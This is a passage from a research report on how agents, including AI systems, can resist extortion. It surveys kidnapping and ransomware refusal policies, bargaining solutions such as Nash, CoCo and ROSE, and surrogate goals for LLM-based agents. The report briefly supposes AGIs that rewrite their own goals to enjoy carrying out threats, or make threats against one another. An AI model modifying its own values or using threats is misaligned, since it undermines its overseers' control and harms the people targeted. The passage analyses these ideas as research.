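A target may also have to pledge refusal before it knows how much harm refusing will do. In Lapan and Sandler's model, a government that has pledged not to negotiate regrets the pledge if terrorists capture somebody important enough, because conceding is then the better option for it. Sandler and Arce conclude that the government would need to remove its own discretion, for example through a constitutional amendment or a severe penalty for giving in. A threatener who doubts a refusal policy has a strong incentive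 to look for an exceptional case in which the target would abandon it.

An AI system that could alter its own goals might be able to refuse threats without relying on forfeits or reputation. It would have to make itself dislike conceding by more than H − R. An agent with Bob's heavier weights would then care more about not yielding than about suffering that it counts as a loss of 9,990. That is a drastic change to make for strategic reasons. It also makes any mistake more harmful, because the agent would refuse a reasonable request that it had wrongly classed as a threat, however much suffering followed.

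Some threateners do not respond to incentives, so they will threaten even someone whom everyone expects to refuse. Suppose that a known refuser receives one threat for every 100 that a known conceder receives, and that the conceder loses 10 each time. With H at 100, the refuser loses 100 in total and the conceder loses 1,000, so refusing is better. With H at 10,000, the refuser loses 10,000 while the conceder still loses 1,000. Refusal then makes sense only if it prevents more than 999 in every 1,000 threats. Forethought's essay shows that the extortion argument is strongest on views that give heavy weight to bad outcomes, which are also the views on which the failure of a refusal policy would be worst.

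A threatener could exploit this deliberately. Suppose that Alice can tell who refuses, and commits to carrying out her threat against two refusers in every thousand, chosen at random. At Bob's heavier weights, he loses 20 on average by refusing and 10 by paying. If he takes her policy as given and reasons like Yudkowsky and Soares's victim, he pays. If he refuses regardless, Alice loses only 0.004 on average, so the policy is profitable for her if the chance that he will pay is more than about 1 in 2,500. She would still have to convince him that she means it, and a Bob who never gives in would bring her no income, though he would lose twice as much on average as he would by paying.

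## What ransom and ransomware policies show about refusal

Governments and companies have refused extortionists for decades. Most of the evidence on how refusal works in practice comes from kidnapping and from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Studies disagree about how much refusal deters kidnappers, but there is stronger evidence that refusers fare worse once they have been targeted.

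### Whether refusal deters kidnappers

The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since March 1973. That month, members of Black September who were holding diplomats in Khartoum demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that his government would not give in to blackmail. The terrorists heard the news and killed two Americans and a Belgian within hours.

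Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, looked for signs of deterrence in a database of 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016 and found no clear pattern. Kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, at least 118 in the 1990s and 48 in the 2000s. The average was only eight a year, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect, and nobody knows how many Americans would have been kidnapped under a different policy.

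Jenkins says the policy might fail to deter kidnappers because they may not know about it, believe it, or care about it. Unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly criminal gangs after cash, carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings. Such gangs don't mind whether a government or a family pays, and the US government has never stopped families and employers from paying. It also broke its own rule in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. The kidnappers there released some captives and seized others.

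The best evidence for deterrence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016), which tests a US official's claim that kidnappers were avoiding Americans and Britons because they expected no ransom. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate, and estimates when that rate changed. They applied it to three groups: the US and UK, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. Depending on the group, kidnappers' success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

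The groups differ less in practice than their official policies suggest. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained a concession from somebody, not necessarily the hostage's own government:

| Hostages' nationality | Cases with a concession, 1978–2000 | Cases with a concession, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
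| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Before 2001, kidnappers won concessions for Americans more often than for citizens of countries with a reputation for paying. After 2001, they won concessions in about one in ten cases involving Americans and about one in four involving citizens of those countries. Kidnappers still won some concessions in both groups, so the comparison cannot show what a policy of never conceding would do.

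Geography is the main confounder. The kidnapping rate rose after 2006 for the European Union group and after 2008 for the ten reported payers. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa in this period, and Europeans were easier to find there than Americans. Jenkins also cites a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, which found that jihadists mostly seized whoever was within reach. A country's ransom policy cannot deter a kidnapper who learns the victim's nationality only afterwards.

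New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) is less favourable to refusal. The think tank used public sources to compile a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001, then compared them by nationality. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons.

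These raw counts don't adjust for how many citizens of each country were in dangerous places, which makes the US total hard to interpret. Britain and France are easier to compare because their populations are about the same size. They had nearly the same number of hostages despite opposite policies, which is some evidence against a large deterrent effect, although their citizens did not travel to the same places.

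### What happened to the hostages

The differences are much larger after capture. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than the UK, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. In Syria, ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages, while all four of its American hostages died, three of them murdered.

Refusal to pay is probably not the only reason jihadists released American and British hostages less often. The US and UK were fighting them in Iraq and Afghanistan, and killing American and British citizens had propaganda value. Loertscher and Milton point out, however, that jihadists released French hostages much more often, although they also regard France as an enemy.

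President Sarkozy resolved in 2010 to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison for France. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that change. But at least five of the twelve involved rescue attempts or reprisals for them, and France still paid some ransoms, so refusal alone cannot explain the deaths.

Combining the estimates of deterrence and of hostages' fates gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose jihadists take 100 hostages from a country that refuses, and would take 187 if it conceded, which is the highest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates. With the American record, the refusing country would fail to recover 75 of its 100 hostages, while the conceding country would fail to recover about 36 of its 187, or 19%. Refusal would lead to fewer lost hostages only if the policy itself raised the share lost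 from 19% to less than 36%, and jihadists' hostility accounted for the rest of the American figure. This calculation leaves out what the extra 87 people would suffer in captivity and what terrorists would do with the ransom money, both of which favour refusal.

In the early 1970s, urban guerrillas in Argentina switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping corporate executives because the government refused to make concessions. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Officials may have become safer, but the guerrillas raised more money than before. This is close to what the partial-adoption calculation predicts when threateners can tell who refuses.

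### Italy's attempt to make families refuse

A family has far more reason to pay than a government does. In 1991, Italy tried to stop families from paying by passing a law that required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim and their close relatives. Before then, magistrates could choose whether to do so.

Kidnapping largely disappeared from Italy in the 1990s, but the law probably contributed little, because most of the fall happened before it took effect. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, combined a database built from police records and published accounts with a detailed study of one abduction. Italy had 511 kidnappings for ransom in 1974–1984, an average of 46 a year, and 102 in the following decade, an average of ten a year.

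Barbieri and Mete call the law a "weak explanatory factor" and give more weight to political pressure and tougher policing. At Luino, for example, security forces killed four would-be kidnappers before they could act. The drugs trade also offered criminals an easier living. Ransoms probably continued after 1991, some paid secretly by the state.

Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2012), in *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration*, examined whether the law shortened captivity. They used 134 Sardinian cases from 1960 to 2010 in which the victim survived, and estimated how various factors changed the chance that captivity would end on a given day. The law had no significant effect in their basic model. Once they allowed for an underlying trend toward longer kidnappings, captivity was about three times as likely to end on any given day after the law as before it.

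That average combines two groups of Sardinian kidnappers. After 1991, some settled within days, perhaps before the authorities could freeze anything, while others held victims for around 200 days. There were few cases after the law, and the sample leaves out 28 deaths, so it cannot show whether the freeze made kidnapping more lethal. Changes in sentencing also make the freeze's effect harder to isolate. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that deaths became more common when Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, because killing the hostage then added less to the sentence. The trend reversed when Italy raised the penalty for murder.

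The law could also fail to prevent a payment and still leave the hostage to suffer. Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. They still collected five billion lire, half their original demand, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* reported that public protests over this case and another led a senator to propose making ransom payments legal again.

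### Ransomware victims pay less often, but attacks continue

Much of the data on ransomware payments comes from incident-response firms, which help victims recover and negotiate. Refusal has become the usual response in their figures, which cover only their own clients. According to press accounts of Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025), 23% of the firm's clients paid in the third quarter of 2025. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), also from Coveware, reports a slight rise in the third.

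Another incident-response firm, GuidePoint, saw the same trend. The share of its clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). The sample is tiny, since about nine of 18 clients paid in the earlier period and six of 29 in the later one.

For *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), the security vendor Sophos instead surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees in 17 countries. It found that 48% of victims whose data the attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, about the same as in previous years.

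| Source and period | Who is counted | Share who paid | Size of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | The firm's clients | 15% where criminals only stole data | Average $1.88 million, median $150,000 |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | The firm's clients | Just over 20% overall | Average $1.03 million, median $400,000 |
| Hinton on GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiation clients | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
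| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organisations with encrypted data | 48% | Median $769,000 |

Victims seem to refuse mainly when refusing does them little harm. If criminals have only copied the data, a victim who pays gets only a promise to delete it, which nobody can check. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found it had kept data it had promised to delete. Encryption can stop a business from operating, and victims pay much more often to undo it, even though two-thirds of those in the Sophos survey restored data from backups. Most of these refusals are therefore ordinary calculations about a single attack, and they give little evidence of whether victims would keep to a refusal policy when the harm was severe.

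Ransomware attacks have not fallen along with payments. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026 and an increase in active gangs. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives a different firm's count of 2,627 attacks, also a record. Such counts rely heavily on the gangs' own claims. Gangs often publish the names of victims who won't pay, so more refusals could raise the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

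Attacks can also remain profitable when few victims pay. In GuidePoint's cases, the average income per negotiation fell from about $120,000 to $66,000 in a year as more victims refused, and larger payments kept it from falling further. If an attack costs a gang a few thousand dollars, $66,000 is still an excellent return, and the gang would lose money only if nearly all victims refused.

Refusal seems to change which threats criminals make. The CL0P gang pioneered mass data theft in 2021, and Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to a quarter of victims in its first campaign paid. As the returns from stolen data decline, Coveware expects some gangs to go back to disrupting their victims' operations, a threat that is harder to refuse. Other criminals have concentrated on victims with unusually sensitive data, such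 as law firms.

### Bans on ransomware payments

A payment ban makes refusal compulsory for a class of targets. On 3 December 2026, the British government announced that it would ban schools, councils, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The ban is not yet law, and the government plans to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

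Private companies that do not run critical infrastructure will remain free to pay ransoms. The government considered requiring victims to get a licence first but dropped the idea, according to Martin (2026) in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*. Medium and large organisations will instead have to report attacks within 72 hours, and will disclose any payment only after making it.

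Public bodies are a sensible place to test a ban on ransom payments, since 72% of the state and local government victims in the Sophos survey paid, the highest share of any sector. The test is also dangerous, because the ban's effect depends on how gangs choose their targets. If they choose carefully, they may leave hospitals alone and attack private companies instead. If they attack whoever has a weak password, hospitals will suffer the same attacks but won't be allowed to pay to end them.

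Some American states already bar their public bodies from paying ransoms, including North Carolina since 2021 and Florida since 2022. Testing whether these laws deter attacks would require reliable counts of attacks on similar public bodies with and without a ban, but many attacks go unreported. The British security minister, Dan Jarvis, admitted that his government still lacks a comprehensive picture of ransomware incidents. Britain's new reporting rules may make its ban easier to evaluate than the American ones.

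### How far the comparison carries

Human extortionists can rarely be sure of a target's policy. A kidnapper may have heard that the US government doesn't pay ransoms but expect the hostage's employer to, and a ransomware gang often breaks in before it knows whether the victim will pay. AI systems that could inspect each other's commitments might be deterred by a refusal policy that human extortionists would ignore or disbelieve. The poor results of refusal policies among people are therefore weak evidence that refusal would fail among such systems.

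People can also pay in secret, which makes everyone else's refusal less believable. Leaked chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group included the names of several victims who had paid to keep their incidents quiet. Secret payments also distort the research, because a victim who seems to have refused successfully may have paid. Paying in secret would be harder for an AI system whose conduct others could audit.

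The human record against extortion looks better than it otherwise might because extortionists are often punished. Jenkins concludes that what happens to the kidnappers matters more than anyone's policy on concessions. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, yet the crime is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In the early 1970s, Brazil conceded to kidnappers, Uruguay refused, and in Argentina the government refused while companies paid. By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, mainly because the governments crushed the groups responsible, often brutally. In a multipolar world, no higher authority could arrest a major power that made threats.

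## Bargaining rules that give threats no leverage

An agent that refuses all threats has to know which demands are threats. If Bob misses one, Alice can exploit him, and if he mistakes an honest price for a threat, he loses a deal that would have helped him. To tell threats from honest prices, he needs a baseline, which is a view of what would happen if he and Alice could not negotiate.

### Two baselines for one road

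Suppose Bob's trucks have crossed Alice's land for years on a private road that saves him 30 a year. The traffic costs Alice nothing. Closing the road would cost her 2 a year for a gate and a guard, and she tells Bob she will close it unless he pays her 10.

We could judge her demand by whether it leaves Bob worse off than he would have been without Alice. It doesn't, because without her there would be no road, and he is still 20 better off after paying. By this test she is charging a reasonable toll. We could also judge it by what Alice would do if Bob couldn't pay her. She would leave the road open, so she plans to close it only to get his money, and by this test she is threatening him. The two tests agreed when Alice threatened to mistreat animals, but they disagree here. If Alice thinks she is charging a toll and Bob thinks he is resisting extortion, the road closes and they lose 32 a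 year between them.

Alice can also change what she would do without a deal. If she builds holiday cottages beside the road and truck noise drives guests away, she might be 3 better off with the road closed. Her demand for 10 then counts as a trade on either view.

Bargaining theorists have mostly avoided classifying demands as threats or trades. They choose a baseline and calculate from it what each side should get.

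### Nash's variable threats

John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should pick the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would get if they failed to agree (the disagreement point). If they can pay each other in money that both value equally, they split the gains evenly. Nash took the disagreement point as given in 1950, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to bargainers who can choose what will happen if talks fail.

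*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the theory as a two-stage game. Each side first commits to a threat. They then divide what is available by Nash's original rule, using the outcome if both threats were carried out as the disagreement point. They always reach a deal, so neither side carries out its threat, but the threats determine the terms.

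In the original threat game, tormenting the animals gives Alice a payoff of −2 and Bob a payoff of −100. Suppose Alice commits to doing it if talks fail, and they can now negotiate the size of the payment. Agreement makes them better off by 102 in total, or 51 each. That takes Alice from −2 to 49 and Bob from −100 to −49, so Bob pays Alice 49 not to torment the animals.

Under Nash's solution, Bob pays Alice (H − C)/2, half the difference between the harm to him and the cost to her. If she could hurt him ten times as much, he would pay 499. A worse threat raises his payment by half of any extra harm, whereas it would gain Alice nothing against a target who is certain to refuse. She would even choose a threat that cost her 1 more to carry out if it hurt Bob by 2 more.

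The solution assumes that both sides are bound to carry out their threats, which is a lot to assume in a single encounter. But Abreu and Pearce found that reputation can lead to the same split in a long negotiation. In their model, the two sides can sign enforceable contracts, and there is a small chance that each is a stubborn type that follows a fixed strategy. A rational bargainer can secure almost its full Nash share by imitating a stubborn type that demands that share and carries out Nash's recommended threat until the other side gives in. So agents who would like to ignore threats may meet others who have good reason to make them.

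### The cooperative-competitive value

In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) show that when two players can pay each other, Nash's solution and its main rivals all give the same answer. They call this answer the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, and calculate it by splitting the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's CoCo value is the best result available in the cooperative part plus what the player can secure in the competitive part.

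In their example, two hot-dog sellers, here called Carol and Dan, each choose between an airport with 40 customers a day and a beach with 100. Carol makes $1 per hot dog and Dan makes $2. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally. Each cell gives Carol's daily profit, then Dan's.

| | Dan at the airport | Dan at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Carol at the airport | $20, $40 | $40, $200 |
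| Carol at the beach | $100, $80 | $50, $100 |

The best total is $240, with Carol at the airport and Dan at the beach, for an average of $120 each. If each tried only to outdo the other, both would go to the beach, where Carol would earn $50 less than Dan. Subtracting half of that difference from Carol's $120 and adding it to Dan's gives CoCo values of $95 for Carol and $145 for Dan. Dan gets the beach and pays Carol $55 a day.

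This seems fair enough, since each of them would go to the beach anyway without an agreement. But suppose Carol acquires a device that can spoil $80 of Dan's daily profit at no cost to her. Her CoCo value rises to $135 and his falls to $105, so she gains $40 a day from a device she never uses. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* traces the problem to the competitive part, in which each side maximises its own utility minus the other's, so hurting Dan by a dollar is worth as much to Carol as earning a dollar herself.

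*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) extends the same approach to any number of players. With more players, the power to obstruct can be worth a lot. In one example, a large population can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, and the regulator's position is worth 25% of the population's output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42%. The value falls quickly if obstruction also harms the regulator. A single regulator who expected a punishment equal to half the lost output would have a position worth only about 6%.

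Kalai and Kalai also show that, in games without private information, the CoCo value is the only one that satisfies five conditions:

- The players achieve the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
- A player who earns more than the other in every outcome gets at least as much overall.
- Adding an option that only duplicates a mixture of existing ones changes nothing.
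- Gaining an option never lowers a player's value.

Together, these conditions reward whoever can do the most damage, even though each sounds reasonable on its own. A bargaining rule that gives threats no leverage must violate at least one of them.

### The ROSE value

Random-order surplus extraction (ROSE), a rule proposed in 2022, drops the last condition. It assumes that, without an agreement, each party would do what is best for itself, even if another action would hurt the other party more.

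In the simplest case, where only Alice can act and Bob can only pay, Alice gets exactly what her favourite action would have given her, and Bob gets everything else. The table compares this with the CoCo value for the report's earlier examples and for an ordinary farm, with invented numbers.

| What Alice could do | Bob pays under CoCo | Bob pays under ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| Torment animals (costs her 2, costs Bob 100) | 49 | 0 |
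| Close the road (costs her 2, costs Bob 30) | 14 | 0 |
| Close the road after building cottages (gains her 3, costs Bob 30) | 16.5 | 3 |
| Run a harsh farm because it is cheaper (gains her 5, costs Bob 20) | 12.5 | 5 |

Under ROSE, Bob compensates Alice for what she gives up but pays nothing for her restraint. This can be hard on honest sellers. A baker who has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away can charge no more than a cent for it. To recover the cost of the ingredients, he has to agree on a price before he bakes.

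ROSE's inventor proved that, when only one side can act, ROSE is the only rule that meets five conditions. Each side must get at least what it could guarantee alone, and the two sides together must achieve the largest possible total. Adding redundant options must not change the outcome, and extra options must never leave the acting side worse off. The last condition, threat resistance, is that the outcome must not change if Alice gains a way to hurt Bob without any loss to herself.

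The proof starts from a game in which Alice can choose the ROSE outcome or any of her original actions that leave Bob at least as well off. The first and second conditions force the ROSE outcome here. Alice then gains the power to destroy her own payoff and Bob's at will, which doesn't change the result, by threat resistance. She can now imitate all her other original actions by choosing the ROSE outcome and destroying part of it, so adding those actions changes nothing. The last step removes the destructive power and the ROSE option, which leaves the original game. Alice's payoff stays the same, because losing options cannot raise it and she can still take her favourite action, which keeps it from falling.

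When both sides can act, an imaginary coin toss decides who moves first. If Carol wins it, she goes to the beach. Without a payment, Dan would follow her and make $100, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport, where he makes $80. She keeps $80. Dan can do better by guaranteeing her that $80 if she takes the airport instead, which raises their total to $240 and leaves him with $160. If Dan wins the toss, he takes the beach and pays Carol $10 to stay away, which leaves him with $190 and her with $50. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases, $65 for Carol and $175 for Dan.

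Carol's share is (*M* + *E*₁ − *E*₂)/2, where *M* is the largest possible total and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the most that she and Dan could each extract by moving first. The CoCo value has the same form but replaces *E*₁ − *E*₂ with the margin by which Carol could outdo Dan if each tried to beat the other.

Carol's device now gains her nothing. If she moves first and spoils $80 of Dan's profit wherever he goes, the total and what he could earn on his own both fall by $80, so the amount she can extract is unchanged. ROSE's inventor proved that this holds for any number of players and for devices of any finite strength, and that every player gets at least what they could guarantee alone. Small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in the result, so an agent that slightly enjoyed using such a device would get only slightly more.

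The guarantee covers only harm that falls on the target whatever the target does. Suppose Carol's device instead works only at the beach and can wipe out all of Dan's profit there. If she moves first and takes the beach, Dan's best alternative is the airport, so she no longer has to pay him $20 to go there. Her ROSE value rises from $65 to $75. This $10 gain is much smaller than the $35 she would gain under CoCo, but she still benefits from the threat. If both sides could ruin every response except surrender, the result would be roughly a coin toss over who gets their way.

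Another loophole comes from taking each side's preferences as given. Miller and colleagues suggested that an AGI might rewrite its own goals to enjoy carrying out threats. If Alice came to value tormenting animals at 30, ROSE would treat this as her favourite action and award her 30 for giving it up.

ROSE and CoCo also assume that the parties can pay each other. In the shorter *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai list binding agreements, side payments and indifference to risk among the requirements for their solution. These requirements are easier to accept in a dispute over hot dogs than in one over most of what an agent owns. A version of ROSE covers cases without money, but it can give several answers to the same problem, and its inventor had no proof that it always gives an answer.

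### Turning down unfair offers some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) assumes that an agent already has an idea of a fair split, and asks how it should treat others who want more. In his example, you and another agent will get 8 each if you fail to cooperate. You think the fair result is 12 each, while the other agent sincerely thinks it is 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you accept 11, you encourage everyone to claim that fairness favours them. If you refuse outright, you both get 8.

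Yudkowsky suggested settling for about 10 for you and 11 for the other agent. You get less than you would by giving in, but the other agent also gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting your split. Stuart Armstrong replied with a more generous version in which each side receives what the *other* considers its fair share, here 11 and 12. This wastes less, but the other agent now gets 12 whether or not it overreaches, so it has no reason not to. Giving it slightly less than 12 when it overreaches is enough to fix this.

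Yudkowsky later replaced the reduced settlement with a lottery. Suppose you and a proposer have 10 to divide, and you think 5 each is fair. If the proposer asks to keep 6, you accept with probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5, and so gains nothing by asking for more than a fair share. If the proposer asks for 8, you accept with probability just under 5/8. You still get something from most unfair offers, whereas rejecting them all would get you nothing.

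The same method works for threats, but how often you can give in depends on what a refusal costs the other side. In a game of Chicken where a crash costs each driver 100, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be worth an average of 2 to each. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, you can swerve 97% of the time and still leave that driver with less than 2 on average. In the threat game, a refusal costs Alice only 2, so Bob's limit is still one time in six.

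You also need to know what the other side stands to gain. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a claimant who takes a share of resources and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of the claim. Some conflict occurs even though both know each other's preferences perfectly, and the risk of conflict rises with the noise. Repeating the game can deter aggressive claims if the claimant also sees the responder's signal, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it.

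### When the disagreement is sincere

The lottery removes the gain from pretending to have a self-serving idea of fairness, but agents who sincerely hold one still lose by it. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 10, each believes they deserve more than half, and each uses Yudkowsky's rule to respond to the other's demands. The table shows the average outcome when Alice proposes the split she thinks is fair.

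| What each thinks they deserve | Chance Bob accepts | Alice gets | Bob gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 67% | 4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 11% | 1 | 0.1 | 8.9 |

Alice would do very slightly better by offering what Bob considers fair. But if she did this for everyone, people would have a reason to raise their idea of what they deserve, which the rule is meant to prevent.

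*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) gives a formal version of the 2013 proposal. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the players choose the best outcome that lies in every set. Such an outcome provably exists as long as what each player will accept varies smoothly with what the others do, but it may not be a good one. In one example, two players could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every bit that a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other lose a little more. Asking for 10% more than an equal share leaves each with about 0.77, which is 23% less than that share.

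When talks over a surplus fail, the two sides lose only the surplus, but they can lose far more if one of them has made a threat. Kokotajlo's two AGIs, which went to war because they used different formulas for a fair split, would probably do better with a calibrated lottery, since their formulas often give similar answers and a small difference would mean only a small chance of war. But Nash's solution and ROSE differ much more. In the threat game, if Alice follows Nash and Bob follows ROSE, she believes he owes her 49 and he believes he owes her nothing. If she demands 49, he can accept only about 4% of the time without making the threat profitable. If she has already bound herself to carry out the threat, she will do so about 96% of the time, and each time the two of them lose 102.

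Alice and Bob also have opposite interests in which standard to adopt, because Nash's solution favours agents who are good at causing harm and ROSE favours their targets. They may therefore end up bargaining over the rule instead. Adopting ROSE does little to protect a target unless potential threateners accept a similar standard, and those with the most destructive power have the least reason to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* starts instead from the possibility that early AGIs will make incompatible demands, and looks for improvements that do not depend on agreeing what is fair.

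## Surrogate goals and their tests in language models

Agents that cannot agree on what is fair may still want a failed negotiation to do as little damage as possible. An agent that might be threatened can try to limit the damage by adopting a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it would not otherwise care about but defends as firmly as its real goals. Threateners then have a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead of the real ones. If a threatener carries out such a threat, the agent loses nothing it originally valued.

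### How a surrogate goal redirects a threat

In the main example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Bob hands some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. This is the default threat, aimed at something Bob really cares about.

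Suppose Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on attack ads. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market. This surrogate threat is as likely to work as a threat to run the ads. If the agent refuses and she carries it out, she loses the same $100 she would have spent on the ads, but Bob's business is unharmed.

This works only if burning the money costs Alice no more than running the ads, and the agent is at least as likely to concede to the surrogate threat as to the default one. Alice must also have good reason to believe the agent is that likely to concede. If the two threats seem equally good to her, she may still choose the ads, so the agent should care slightly more about the surrogate. Bob could instead commit the agent to conceding less often to default threats. But if Alice then overlooked the surrogate goal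 through incompetence, she would threaten to run the ads, and the agent would be more likely to refuse than before.

The original threat game shows how much Bob gains. Suppose his agent concedes half the time, and Alice carries out her threat whenever the agent refuses.

| | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain | Destroyed by an executed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threat | 55 | 4 | 102 |
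| Surrogate threat | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Bob's loss falls by 50 because executed threats no longer hurt him. The remaining 5 is his average loss from conceding. Alice still earns 4 per threat, so she has as much reason to threaten him as before.

Surrogate goals help more when the threatened harm is greater. With Bob's heavier weights, where an executed threat counts as a loss of 10,000, a surrogate goal cuts his average loss from 5,005 to 5, while a refusal policy becomes more dangerous. People who give bad outcomes heavy weight therefore have the most to gain from surrogate goals, provided that threateners do switch targets.

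Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in the first published account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017). Researchers now treat surrogate goals as a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off.

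Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive overall. Making them more attractive would encourage extortion, while making them less attractive, as a refusal policy does, could lead threateners to punish the target to discourage such policies. They would aim the punishment at the target's original goals, since those are what it cares about when deciding whether to change. An agent that wants to try a refusal policy as well might therefore do better to adopt the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment also falls on the surrogate.

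### Choosing something harmless to care about

Baumann's example of a surrogate goal is preventing the existence of platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so an agent with this goal can pursue its other goals undisturbed until somebody threatens to make one. The agent could also object to the spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat. It would then need to recognise threats, which brings back the problem of telling extortion from an honest price.

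The surrogate must also be separate from what the agent already values. "Prevent murder" would be a poor surrogate for someone who fears being killed, because a death threat would target both goals at once. Even if the goals are unrelated, Alice might threaten both to apply as much pressure as possible. Baumann suggests letting the surrogate harm grow without limit, for example with the size of the sphere. A threatener who wanted more pressure could then threaten a bigger sphere instead of the original goal.

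Circumstances can upset the balance between the two threats. If platinum becomes cheap, threatening to make spheres becomes easier, and if industry uses up the supply, threateners may go back to targeting the original goal. Baumann therefore considers a rule that picks a surrogate for each situation that is about as easy to threaten as the real goal. Burning money has an advantage as the surrogate threat because burning $100 always costs $100.

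In a more ambitious version, the agent would choose a surrogate goal whose violation is *good* by its original values. It might commit to dreading a nearly ideal outcome, so that a threatener would have to bring that outcome about to punish it. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle. An agent that always dreaded the outcome would try to prevent it even when nobody was making threats, so it would have to dread the outcome only in response to a threat.

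### When the threatener knows which threat is cheaper

Bob may not know which threat would cost Alice less to carry out. Burning $100 costs her $100, but attack ads might also bring her customers or expose her to a lawsuit. If the ads would cost her less overall for reasons only she knows, she may threaten to run them and ignore the surrogate.

*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, a follow-up to the 2017 essay, recommends making the surrogate goal a more attractive target than the original goal, so that threateners choose it even when some private information favors targeting the original. If everyone knew all the costs, a tiny difference in attractiveness would be enough. With private information, Bob needs a larger difference, which weakens his bargaining position.

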